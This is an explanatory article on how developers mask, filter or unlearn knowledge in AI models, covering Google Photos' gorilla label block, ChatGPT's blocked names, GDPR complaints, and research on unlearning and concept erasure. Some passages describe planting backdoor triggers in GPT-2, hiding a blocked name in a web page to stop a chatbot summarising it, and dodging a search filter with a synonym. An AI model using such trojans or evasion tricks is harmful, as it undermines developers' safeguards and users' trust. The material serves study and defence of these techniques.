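The test also showed that the rule blocked specific words. The app could find capuchins and colobus monkeys as long as the user left out the word "monkey", and searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked well. When the reporters uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" found some of them, but searches for the animals' names did not.

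The New York Times repeated the test five years later with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and by then it couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, though it did find lemurs. This suggests that Google had added to its list. A spokesman said that Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app was similar, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

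There is some evidence that Google's technology could recognise the animals all along. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture, it didn't name the animal but displayed photographs of other gorillas. WIRED had also noted that Google let some of its other public systems detect gorillas. This doesn't prove what the Photos model had learned, since Lens is a different product and can match pictures by appearance without a label. Nobody outside Google could check what the model had learned, or whether Google had fixed the original fault, because the mask hid correct labels as well as wrong ones.

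Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the decision to remove the label, "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search for gorillas and that a single repeat of the mistake would do serious harm. With billions of users, even an extremely rare error will happen to somebody. This is a good argument for masking as a product decision, whether or not the model has forgotten anything. But masking one label doesn't prevent related errors under other labels. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reported that racist results had continued in both companies' image labelling.

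The 2023 test appears to be the latest systematic one. In June 2026, ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reported complaints that the app's new AI search struggled to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The mask may still be in place, or the new search may just be unreliable, which was the users' general complaint.

Google Photos still blocks searches for some words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* described a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" all failed, even though he said cannabis was legal where he lived. Searching for a synonym, "hemp", got past the block and brought up the pictures. Android Authority suspected the safety filters of Gemini, Google's AI model, but the older search feature, which doesn't use Gemini, failed as well.

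### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the chatbot began its reply, then deleted everything it had written and showed an error message. The error also appeared when a user put the name anywhere in a prompt. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. The database's record of the incident also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

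The rule seems to have matched exact strings. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild" and broke off only when it reached "David Mayer". Some users suspected that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had never asked OpenAI to remove his name. The broken-off replies also suggest that the rule acted on the text outside the model, since a mask on the logits would have made the model choose a different word and carry on.

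OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the problem. The second statement attributes the listing of "David Mayer" to a mistake, but doesn't explain why the list existed or how the other names got onto it. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several of the other names still triggered the error after the fix.

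Brian Hood's case offers a likely reason. Hood, an Australian mayor, once worked for a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and his lawyers said he alerted the authorities to bribery there. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT told users he was among those found guilty of the bribery. His lawyers raised the possibility of suing OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* concluded that OpenAI had responded by hard-coding ChatGPT to break on his name. This is an outside critic's inference, but it fits the facts.

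If this is right, the mask stopped the false story, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that Hood had exposed the bribery. A rule that matches a name can't separate true statements from false ones, or one David Mayer from another. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, such rules could also help attackers. For example, if a listed name always ends the conversation, someone could hide it in a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising the page.

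### Blocking under European data protection law

A person whom a chatbot has described falsely may want more than to have the output blocked. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected and a qualified right to have their data erased. The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, has argued in two complaints against OpenAI that blocking an output neither corrects nor erases the data.

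noyb filed the first complaint in April 2024 with the Austrian data protection authority, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said correction was technically impossible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts that contained the person's name, but this would also block all other information about the person.

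OpenAI had no narrower option of that kind because masking one wrong date spreads its probability among the other dates, most of which are also wrong. A correction would have to make the right date in particular more likely, and a mask can do that only by forbidding all the other answers.

In March 2025, noyb filed the second complaint in Norway, about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. But noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model, and that a company doesn't stop processing data by hiding it from users. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older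 version of ChatGPT, and that web search had since improved its accuracy.

Whether masking is a sufficient remedy depends largely on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that they do not, in which case people's rights would apply to a system's inputs and outputs, and reliably blocking the output might be enough. In December of that year, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. If a particular model does contain the data, noyb's argument is much stronger, because a mask leaves the weights unchanged.

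The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to its counterpart in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025.

### When the forbidden item is a passage

Names and labels are short, so a developer can list them. Copyrighted text and private documents are harder to list, because a language model may have memorised long passages from its training data and a developer might want to stop it from reproducing any of them. For instance, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code.

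One solution is to list every run of, say, ten consecutive words in the protected texts. Before the model adds a word, the system checks whether that word would complete a listed run. If it would, the system masks the word and the model must choose another. This guarantees that no run of ten words from a protected text appears in the output, and the system can enforce it without interpreting the passage.

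The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies. If a model copies a hundred-word passage but changes every tenth word, it reproduces 90 of the words without breaking the rule, because the longest matching run is nine words. A developer could shorten the runs to five words, but then the list would contain many common phrases, such as "at the end of the", and the mask would start to interfere with ordinary writing. No run length both blocks all near-copies and leaves common phrases alone.

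A model is also quite likely to produce a near-copy even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. If it has memorised a passage, the mask blocks the most probable next word, but the preceding words still closely match the passage, so the memorised continuation may well become the most probable one again a word or two later.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of rule in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Their mask checked each new word against the training data and prevented all verbatim copying, as they defined it. The models still leaked memorised text in response to prompts slightly altered to ask for it in a different style, and sometimes in response to the original prompts.

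A paraphrase is even harder to block, since it may share no long run of words with the original. The model can spell out the digits of a secret telephone number as words, or state a confidential medical diagnosis in dozens of ordinary ways. A developer could add each new wording to the list after somebody finds it, but the model can produce far more wordings than anyone could list. To catch them, the system would have to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which requires a filter rather than a mask.

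## Layers added to the network

An added layer is a small module that a developer inserts into a trained network to change its activations, the numbers passing through the network. If early turns an input x into activations and late turns those activations into an answer, the original network computes late(early(x)), and the network with an added layer g computes late(g(early(x))). The original weights stay frozen, meaning further training doesn't change them, so deleting g restores the original network.

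The designs below run in order of position, from the network's input to its logits.

### Corrupting the prompt

A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, intervene at this point. A separate classifier estimates the probability p that the prompt concerns something the model should forget. If e stands for the prompt's embeddings, the network receives

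Corrupt(e; σ) if p ≥ τ, and e otherwise

where τ is a threshold and σ is a single number that sets the strength of the corruption. In one version, the corruption is random noise in the first number of each token's embedding, while all the other numbers stay the same. The model then answers a garbled version of the question, usually wrongly.

A standard refusal to every flagged prompt would have been simpler, but the researchers wanted outputs like those of a retrained reference model, which would be unlikely to refuse. Since they normally have no such model, they estimate the score v that it would get on each of several measures. On multiple-choice questions with four options, for example, v might be 25%, the score for guessing. They then look for the σ that minimises

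d(σ) = the average of |score with corruption σ − v| over the measures

The method tunes σ by measuring d at slightly higher and slightly lower values, then moving σ in the direction that reduces d. This needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids the heavy computation of backpropagating through a very large network.

Liu and colleagues tuned σ on one model with 7 billion weights, using 100 questions written by GPT-4, and reused that value for the other models. The table shows accuracy before and after on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

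| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion weights) | 64.2% to 24.7% | 48.3% to 26.5% | 43.1% to 24.4% | 58.9%, unchanged |
| Mixtral (141 billion) | 77.3% to 26.7% | 56.6% to 23.9% | 52.6% to 24.1% | 73.9%, unchanged |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion) | 76.5% to 23.2% | 57.4% to 27.0% | 48.9% to 23.8% | 74.7%, unchanged |

The MMLU scores are the same because any prompt that the classifier doesn't flag reaches the model intact, so side effects depend only on how often the classifier flags the wrong prompts. The classifier was accurate enough to separate closely related subjects. In a test where Zephyr had to forget law but keep jurisprudence, embedding corruption left accuracy on jurisprudence unchanged at 74.1%, while RMU, the unlearning method that changes the weights, lowered it to 37.0%.

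More surprisingly, embedding corruption passed the comparison with a retrained model on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Thaker and colleagues had conceded that a filter that withholds answers would fail this test. One version of embedding corruption produced outputs that the test could barely distinguish from the retrained model's. The weights still contained everything the model had learned about the invented authors, so even a close match with a retrained model's outputs is not evidence that knowledge has been removed.

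The classifier's task was easy on TOFU because the researchers trained it on the entire forget set, so it didn't have to recognise anything new. For WMDP, they trained it on synthetic questions and kept the real ones for the test. They also assumed that users can send prompts but can't access the weights. They claim only "weak unlearning", which requires similar outputs but doesn't guarantee anything about what remains inside the model.

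### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Projection acts further inside the network. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, so that the network represents more of the concept the further its activations point that way. In the small network, A's logit depends only on how far h points along A's own row of weights, v = (1, 1, 0). An added layer can remove that part of h by computing

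h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With h = (2, 1, 1), h·v is 3 and v·v is 2, so the layer subtracts 1.5 × (1, 1, 0) and leaves h′ = (0.5, −0.5, 1). The original weights then give logits of 0, −0.5 and 1.

A's logit will now be 0 for every input, because h′ has no component along A's row. B's row shares neuron 2 with A's, so the layer also lowers B's logit from 1 to −0.5, although B was not a target. B's probability still rises slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14, because A loses so much, but C gains nearly all of what A loses. B's logit is now lower than A's, so A still ranks above B and external K falls only to 0.5. Internal K remains 1 for anyone who can read h before it enters the layer.

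This projection is orthogonal, meaning it subtracts along the same direction it measures. An oblique projection may subtract along a different one. It could measure A's logit, which is 3, and subtract all of it from neuron 1, leaving h′ = (−1, 1, 1). A's logit is again 0 for every input, but B's and C's logits don't change.

| Layer | Activations | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
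| None | (2, 1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0, −0.5, 1 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.63 |
| Oblique projection | (−1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

In a real network, a developer has to estimate the direction from examples labelled by whether they contain the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this while changing the activations as little as possible. Their layer, which is generally an oblique projection, computes

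r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original activations and μ is their average over the data. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The layer subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a concept that is either present or absent.

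LEACE's formula makes the average activations the same for every class. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, can then achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, and that this holds only if the averages are equal. The proof covers convex losses, which include those normally used in training. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on that class's average activations. If all the classes have the same average, the classifier makes the same prediction at each of those averages, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

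The guarantee doesn't rule out every way of detecting the concept. For example, suppose an activation is always 0 for inputs without the concept. For inputs with it, the activation is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, which also averages 0. A linear classifier trained on this activation would do no better than a constant guess, but a rule that checks whether the value differs from 0 would always be right. Ranking inputs by the raw value also beats chance, since an input with the concept has a lower value than one without it in 75% of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about ranking: equal averages don't make every linear score uninformative.

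Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model from Google, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After the projection, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier also became less biased, with the typical gap between how often it correctly recognised men's and women's professions falling from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose back to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier on the altered activations.

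A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over all the biographies, but not within each profession. The activations for male and female nurses may still differ, and a refitted classifier can use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats equality within each group as a separate requirement.

A projection at one layer may not be enough, because a deep network's layers are nonlinear and a later layer may convert a trace that no linear classifier can use into one that a linear classifier can use. Belrose and colleagues therefore tried "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer, starting with the first, and fits each projection to activations that the earlier projections have already changed. They used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven language models with up to 30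 billion weights.

In the largest model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect, so the models rely on information about parts of speech. A model with 6.9 billion weights reached an error of 3.57, worse than the 2.66 for a rule that uses only how common each token is. Almost every sentence requires parts of speech, so these results don't show how much damage removing a narrower target, such as a recipe for a poison, would do. The researchers list narrower concepts as future work.

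SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, is designed to limit the damage. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, it gives the same guarantee against linear classifiers but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task the developer wants to keep. Choosing between LEACE and SPLINCE resembles choosing between the small network's two projections, where both suppress A but only one also protects B.

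### Training a layer to forget

LEACE calculates its layer directly from statistics. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, instead train small "unlearning layers", which they insert after the feed-forward blocks of a language model. They train only about 0.5% as many weights as the model has. If F is the original model and F′ is the model with the layers inserted, training minimises

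L = α·KL(retain) − KL(forget) + λ·L_task − γ·L_words

Each KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of F and F′, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps F′ close to F on the retain set. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes F′ away from F on the forget set. L_task is the model's error on its normal task for the retain set. L_words is its error in guessing hidden words in the forget set, and the minus sign rewards the model for guessing badly. Training alternates between a pass through the retain set and a pass through the forget set, which makes it more stable.

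Chen and Yang used T5, a language model from Google, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then asked it to forget 0.5% of its 20,000 training reviews, chosen because they mentioned particular names. The results for the smaller version of T5 were:

| Model | Accuracy on new reviews | Accuracy on forgotten reviews | Error in guessing hidden words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 100% | 1.46 | n/a |
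| Retrained without the reviews | 92.8% | 92.5% | 1.52 | 6,685 seconds |
| Original with unlearning layers | 93.0% | 65.7% | 1.78 | 1,200 seconds |

The paper treats a lower score on the forgotten reviews as better forgetting. By that standard, the added layers beat every other method tested, and they took less than a fifth of the time that retraining did. But the model retrained without those reviews still classifies 92.5% of them correctly, because a model that can classify film reviews can also classify ones it wasn't trained on. The layers made the model fail on reviews that should have been easy to classify. On both measures of forgetting in the table, the original model is closer to the retrained model than the model with the added layers is.

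The overshoot was larger when the researchers removed 10% of the reviews. Accuracy on those reviews fell to 57.2%, compared with 90.2% after retraining and 50% for random guessing. The overshoot also appeared in a version of T5 with 3 billion weights. The KL terms seem to cause it, since accuracy on the forgotten 0.5% of reviews was 90.8% when Chen and Yang left those terms out.

The method is better suited to removing mistakes. In another experiment, Chen and Yang gave 10% of the training reviews the wrong label, then used unlearning layers to make the model forget them. The original model repeated 91.2% of the wrong labels, compared with 12.6% for a retrained model and 5.0% for the model with unlearning layers. Accuracy on new reviews rose from 91.8% to 93.0%. Retraining also gives a very low score on the forget set in this case, so the unlearning objective moves the model toward the same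 result as retraining.

Requests to delete data tend to arrive one after another, and a company would soon accumulate layers. Chen and Yang therefore merge them. If layer i has weights Wᵢ and receives activations Xᵢ from its own forget set, the merged layer has the weights

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

This is the least-squares solution, the single layer whose outputs on all the forget sets are closest overall to those of the separate layers. The company needs to store only the products XᵢᵀXᵢ, not the deleted texts, and merging requires no further training. After three requests in one sequence, the merged version scored 92.4% on new reviews, compared with 91.0% for repeatedly training the same layer.

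Chen and Yang intended the term for hidden words to make the forgotten information hard to extract from the model, but it does so only while the layers are in place. F itself is unchanged, so it keeps its 100% accuracy on the forgotten reviews.

### Filtering weights class by class

Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Class Explainable Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*, wrap the layers of an image classifier in a switchboard. For each class c that a developer might want to suppress, they train a list of numbers between 0 and 1. At run time, the network multiplies its frozen weights w by the list for the chosen class:

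w′ = α_c × w

Each number scales a whole component, such as a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image. This resembles switching off single neurons, except that training sets how far each component is turned down. If every number is 1, the network behaves like the original.

The training objective has three parts:

L = λ₀·L_retain + λ₁·(1 / L_forget) + λ₂·R

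L_retain and L_forget are the classification errors on the classes to keep and on the class to forget, and R grows as more components are turned down. Using the reciprocal of L_forget limits how much training can reduce the total by making the forgotten class worse. Raising L_forget from 10 to 100 lowers the reciprocal by only 0.09. If L_forget were subtracted instead, the same change would lower the total by 90, and because L_forget has no upper limit, training could keep reducing the total this way while neglecting the other classes. When the researchers tried subtraction on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on the retained classes fell to between 11% and 19%.

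Using the reciprocal cut accuracy on the forgotten class from 70–82% to 1.5–9.5% across four networks, but it also cut accuracy on the retained classes by 6 to 13 percentage points. Part of the loss on retained classes probably comes from components that several classes share. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the lists showed that one filter helped recognise both dogs and horses, and in a second network, one filter helped recognise cats, deer and dogs.

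One training run covers all the classes, so a company can store one network and a table of lists instead of 1,000 separately unlearned networks. The network keeps its knowledge of dogs, since it recognises them again as soon as the operator selects the list for another class. Poppi and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as removing the knowledge of a class without updating the weights.

### Transforming the logits

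The last place to put a layer is on the logits. A linear transformation replaces each logit with a weighted sum of the original logits. If z is the list of logits and M is a table of weights, the new logits are

z′ = Mz

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, use a transformation of this type, which they call linear filtration, to make a classifier forget an entire class. Ordinary output masking deletes A's logit and leaves the ratio between B and C alone. A linear transformation can also redirect A's logit to similar classes. For the photograph of a car, a developer might drop "automobile" and add half its logit to "truck". The logits for truck and frog become 1 + 0.5×3 = 2.5 and 1, and the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18. (This choice of M is only an illustration. Baumhauer and colleagues derive theirs by a procedure they call normalizing filtration.)

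This layer can be merged into the network's final layer. The original logits are weighted sums of the activations, z = Vh, where V contains the rows for A, B and C, so the new logits are M(Vh) = (MV)h. A developer can multiply M by V once, store the result as the new final layer and discard M and V. In the example, truck's row changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1.5, 0), and A's row no longer exists. Projections can be merged into the next set of weights in the same way if that step is linear.

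Someone who obtains the merged network has no extra layer to delete. But h is still (2, 1, 1), and a probe with the weights (1, 1, 0) still gives a score of 3. An attacker could recover "automobile" by learning only a single row of three weights from some photographs of cars. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge the "shallowness" of their approach and hope for methods that can be absorbed deeper into the network. They define success as weak unlearning, the standard Liu and colleagues later adopted, and leave legal scholars to decide whether this satisfies the right to be forgotten.

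### Hernandez's filters between layers

All these designs require the developer to know what to suppress. Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, tried added layers against behaviour the developer doesn't know about. An attacker who can slip text into a model's training data can plant a trojan, a trigger that makes the model produce a response the attacker chose. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so they have no forget set to train on.

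Hernandez planted five trojans in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The triggers were the words "Alpha", "Beta", "Charlie", "Delta" and "Enter", each paired with a different odd sentence as the response. The response to Alpha began "A great silence lies wildly ahead". He trained the model on simple children's stories mixed with these examples, which made up no more than about 1% of the data. The model learned only the Alpha, Beta and Delta trojans. Hernandez suspects that Charlie failed because it was a common name in the stories.

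He then froze the model and inserted a filter at one point in the network, so that all the activations there had to pass through it:

h′ = U(Dh + a) + b

D compresses the 768 activations for each token, usually to between 100 and 700 numbers, and U expands them back to 768. The terms a and b are constants. He trained the filter to predict the next word in stories that contained no triggers. He hoped it would learn to pass on what was needed to predict ordinary stories and lose the rest, including the trojans. The main text says the filter was trained on about 30,000 tokens, but the appendix says 30,000 examples, which would be far more data.

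Hernandez reports 58 configurations, with filters of different sizes at different points in the network. (The appendix says 50.) He generated ten responses to each trigger in every configuration. On average, the filters roughly halved the share of responses that reproduced the planted sentence exactly:

| Trigger | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Beta | 0.95 | 0.57 |
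| Delta | 0.96 | 0.50 |

These figures overstate how well the filters worked, because a single changed word spoils an exact match. By Hernandez's rough estimate, the filters removed the trojan in about 10% of cases, partly removed it in about 60% and failed in about 30%. In a typical partial removal, the model began the planted sentence and then drifted into a story, as in "A great silence lies in the corner". For Alpha, a measure of overall similarity to the planted sentence fell only from 0.98 to 0.72.

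A filter's position in the network mattered more than its size. Filters worked best in late layers and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. But Hernandez also tried two crude alternatives in each position, setting the activations to zero and adding random noise, and in the best positions these worked about as well as the filters. After the last layer, for example, one filter reduced the similarity for Alpha from 1.00 to 0.16, while zeroing the activations reduced it to 0.19 and adding noise reduced it to 0.13.

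Hernandez writes that the filters consistently outperformed both noise and zeros. His detailed results support this at many other points in the network, but on average the filters prevented fewer exact matches. For Alpha, the exact-match average was 0.50 with filters, 0.13 with noise and 0 with zeros. Wrecking the activations easily stops a model from reproducing a sentence, so a filter is worth having only if the model still writes well with it. Hernandez judged this by reading samples. He ran no standard test of the model's abilities, and names such tests and larger models as the next steps.

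He calls a trojan "removed" if the planted response stops appearing after the trigger, and "erased" only if there is good reason to believe that the model no longer contains it. He claims only removal, because he had no way to establish erasure.

His own experiments gave him reason to be cautious. The model had seemed not to learn the triggers Charlie and Enter, but adding noise to its activations sometimes made it produce their planted sentences. He later found that it also produced them without any interference in perhaps 1% of responses, so they had not been completely dormant. The model also sometimes responded to one trigger with another's sentence, usually Alpha's.

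Hernandez expected each trojan to depend on one direction that a filter could project out. If so, the filter's size should have mattered, but in most cases it made little difference. He suggests that the trojans may be spread across the network, or that a filter may send later layers a signal that cancels them out. If the second explanation is right, the trojan is still in the frozen weights, and the added signal only masks its effect.

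## Erasing and masking neurons

A developer can also disable the neurons that carry the unwanted knowledge, either permanently (neuron erasure) or only while the network runs (neuron masking). The developer first has to find these neurons, and both methods work cleanly only if a few neurons store the knowledge and do little else. Hernandez suspected that his trojans were spread across GPT-2, in which case there may be no such neurons.

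### Scoring neurons one at a time

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, the early Google language model. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Let ā be the value that a neuron normally takes for such a prompt, and let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value a instead. The neuron's attribution score is

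Attr = ā × ∫ P′(αā) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes as the neuron's value changes. The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value and adds up the changes in probability along the way. (The researchers approximated the integral with 20 steps.) If only this one neuron moves, the total is simply P(ā) − P(0), the probability lost by switching it off.

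In the small network, answer A has a probability of 0.79. Switching off neuron 1 lowers that to 0.33, so neuron 1 scores about 0.45. Neuron 2 scores 0.12. Neuron 3 scores −0.06 because it supports only C, so switching it off makes C less likely and A more likely. Dai and colleagues kept every neuron that scored more than a fifth of the highest score for the prompt, a rule that would keep neurons 1 and 2 here.

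Some high-scoring neurons may respond to a prompt's grammar or wording rather than to the fact, so the researchers worded each fact in about nine ways and kept only the neurons that passed for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of the 36,864 neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average lay between two and five.

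The chosen neurons affect the model's recall of facts. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons for high activation alone, setting them to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5%. The knowledge neurons were also more active when a sentence stated the relevant fact. Those for the capital of Ireland were highly active for a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital, and much less active for one that called it an iconic destination.

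But a 29% reduction leaves most of the probability, so other parts of the network must also support the answer. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing about four neurons per fact, and the model kept its original answer about half the time. They suggest editing more neurons when knowledge is more widely distributed.

### Comparing the data to forget with the data to keep

Attribution needs a question with a known answer. To make a model forget a whole category of data, a developer can instead compare how the network behaves on the forget set and the retain set. The simplest measure is a neuron's average activation on the forget set minus its average on the retain set. The developer then disables the neurons with the largest differences.

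A neuron can be very active without making much difference to the answer, so a measure of sensitivity may work better. The Fisher information of a weight w is

F(w) = the average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)²

over examples x with correct labels y. It is large if a slight change in the weight would greatly change the probability of the correct labels. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning with Fisher Masking*, computed what the forget set and the retain set each contribute to F(w), subtracted the second from the first, and set the weights with the largest differences to zero. On most datasets they did this to 2% of the weights.

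They tested the method on image classifiers that had to forget one whole class, using four network designs, four datasets and three random starts for each combination. They also measured the effect of a few more rounds of training on the other classes. The table gives average accuracy over the 48 runs.

| Weights set to zero | Other classes | Forgotten class | Other classes, after further training | Forgotten class, after further training |
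|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 54.1% |
| Random | 68.5% | 84.1% | 75.8% | 27.2% |
| Chosen by activation difference | 65.6% | 4.4% | 75.3% | 0.8% |
| Chosen by Fisher information | 67.4% | 1.4% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Network retrained without the class | n/a | n/a | 76.1% | 0.0% |

Damaging weights at random hardly affected the forgotten class at first, so the choice of weights matters. Fisher information did slightly better than activation differences, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the activation method, because it disabled whole channels of the network while the Fisher method disabled single weights. The researchers' mathematical argument for the Fisher score covers only linear regression, and they say they have no similar result for deep networks.

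Accuracy can't show whether the knowledge is gone, either. Output masking, which leaves the order of the remaining labels unchanged, would score 0% on the forgotten class and at least 74.2% on the others, which is better than any mask in the table achieves before further training.

### Letting training choose the neurons

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, find the neurons in a language model by training a mask. They multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation aᵢ by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, so the block's output becomes

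o = Σ mᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ stands for the neuron's outgoing weights. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the mask to minimise

L = −L_forget + λ·L_neighbour + η·R

L_forget is the model's error on the texts to forget, and its minus sign means that a larger error lowers the total loss. L_neighbour measures how much the mask changes the model's outputs on near-copies of those texts, in which BERT has replaced some words. The near-copies have similar grammar but different details, so this term protects neurons that handle language in general. R grows with the number of neurons the mask turns down.

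After training, the method keeps only the lowest mask values, which belong to about 1% of the neurons, and resets the rest to 1. It scales the chosen neurons by their mask values instead of switching them off, because they are also active for unrelated texts. The method needs no retain set, which helps a company that no longer has its training data.

The researchers tried to make GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights forget passages they had memorised. Average accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell by 0.42% in the smallest model and 0.1% in the largest. Zeroing neurons chosen by attribution did much more damage to the models' general abilities.

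Tests of the mask also showed that the number of neurons selected in a block is a poor guide to where a memory is stored. Training selected more neurons in the early blocks than in the later ones, but in the model with 1.3 billion weights, masking only the first ten blocks reduced a measure of memorisation by 2.26%, while masking later blocks reduced it by 55.03%.

Hou and colleagues say the method eliminates the data's influence, and on the TOFU benchmark it came close to a model retrained without that data. But corrupting the prompts also came close, without removing anything from the model, and resetting the mask's values to 1 restores the original model.

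### Zeroing, scaling and deleting

The small network shows how the ways of disabling a neuron differ. Its activations are h = (2, 1, 1), and A's row of weights is (1, 1, 0).

| Change | Activations | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Neuron 1 scaled by half | (1, 1, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Neuron 1 zeroed | (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
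| Neurons 1 and 2 zeroed | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| A's two weights deleted | (2, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

Zeroing neuron 1 leaves A's probability at one third, because neuron 2 also supports A. Zeroing both neurons reduces A's probability to about 0.21 but also lowers B's logit from 1 to 0, because only neuron 2 supports B. B's probability still rises, since A's logit falls further. Deleting only the two weights that connect the neurons to A leaves B's logit unchanged.

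Zeroing or scaling an activation while the network runs leaves the knowledge in the weights, so A returns to 0.79 as soon as the operator removes the mask.

Nobody can restore deleted weights from the edited file alone, but the effect on the model's knowledge depends on which weights the developer deletes. If the developer deletes only a neuron's outgoing weights, as in the last row of the table, the neuron still detects its pattern, and a probe can still read its activation. Deleting the incoming weights as well makes the activation the same for every input, so the model loses whatever only that neuron detected but keeps any knowledge that other neurons also carry.

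### Erasing four relations from BERT

Dai and colleagues tried permanent erasure on four kinds of fact that often reveal personal information. For each kind, such as a person's place of birth, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

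| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 to 2,996 | 120.3 to 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 to 38.3 | 143.6 to 149.5 |
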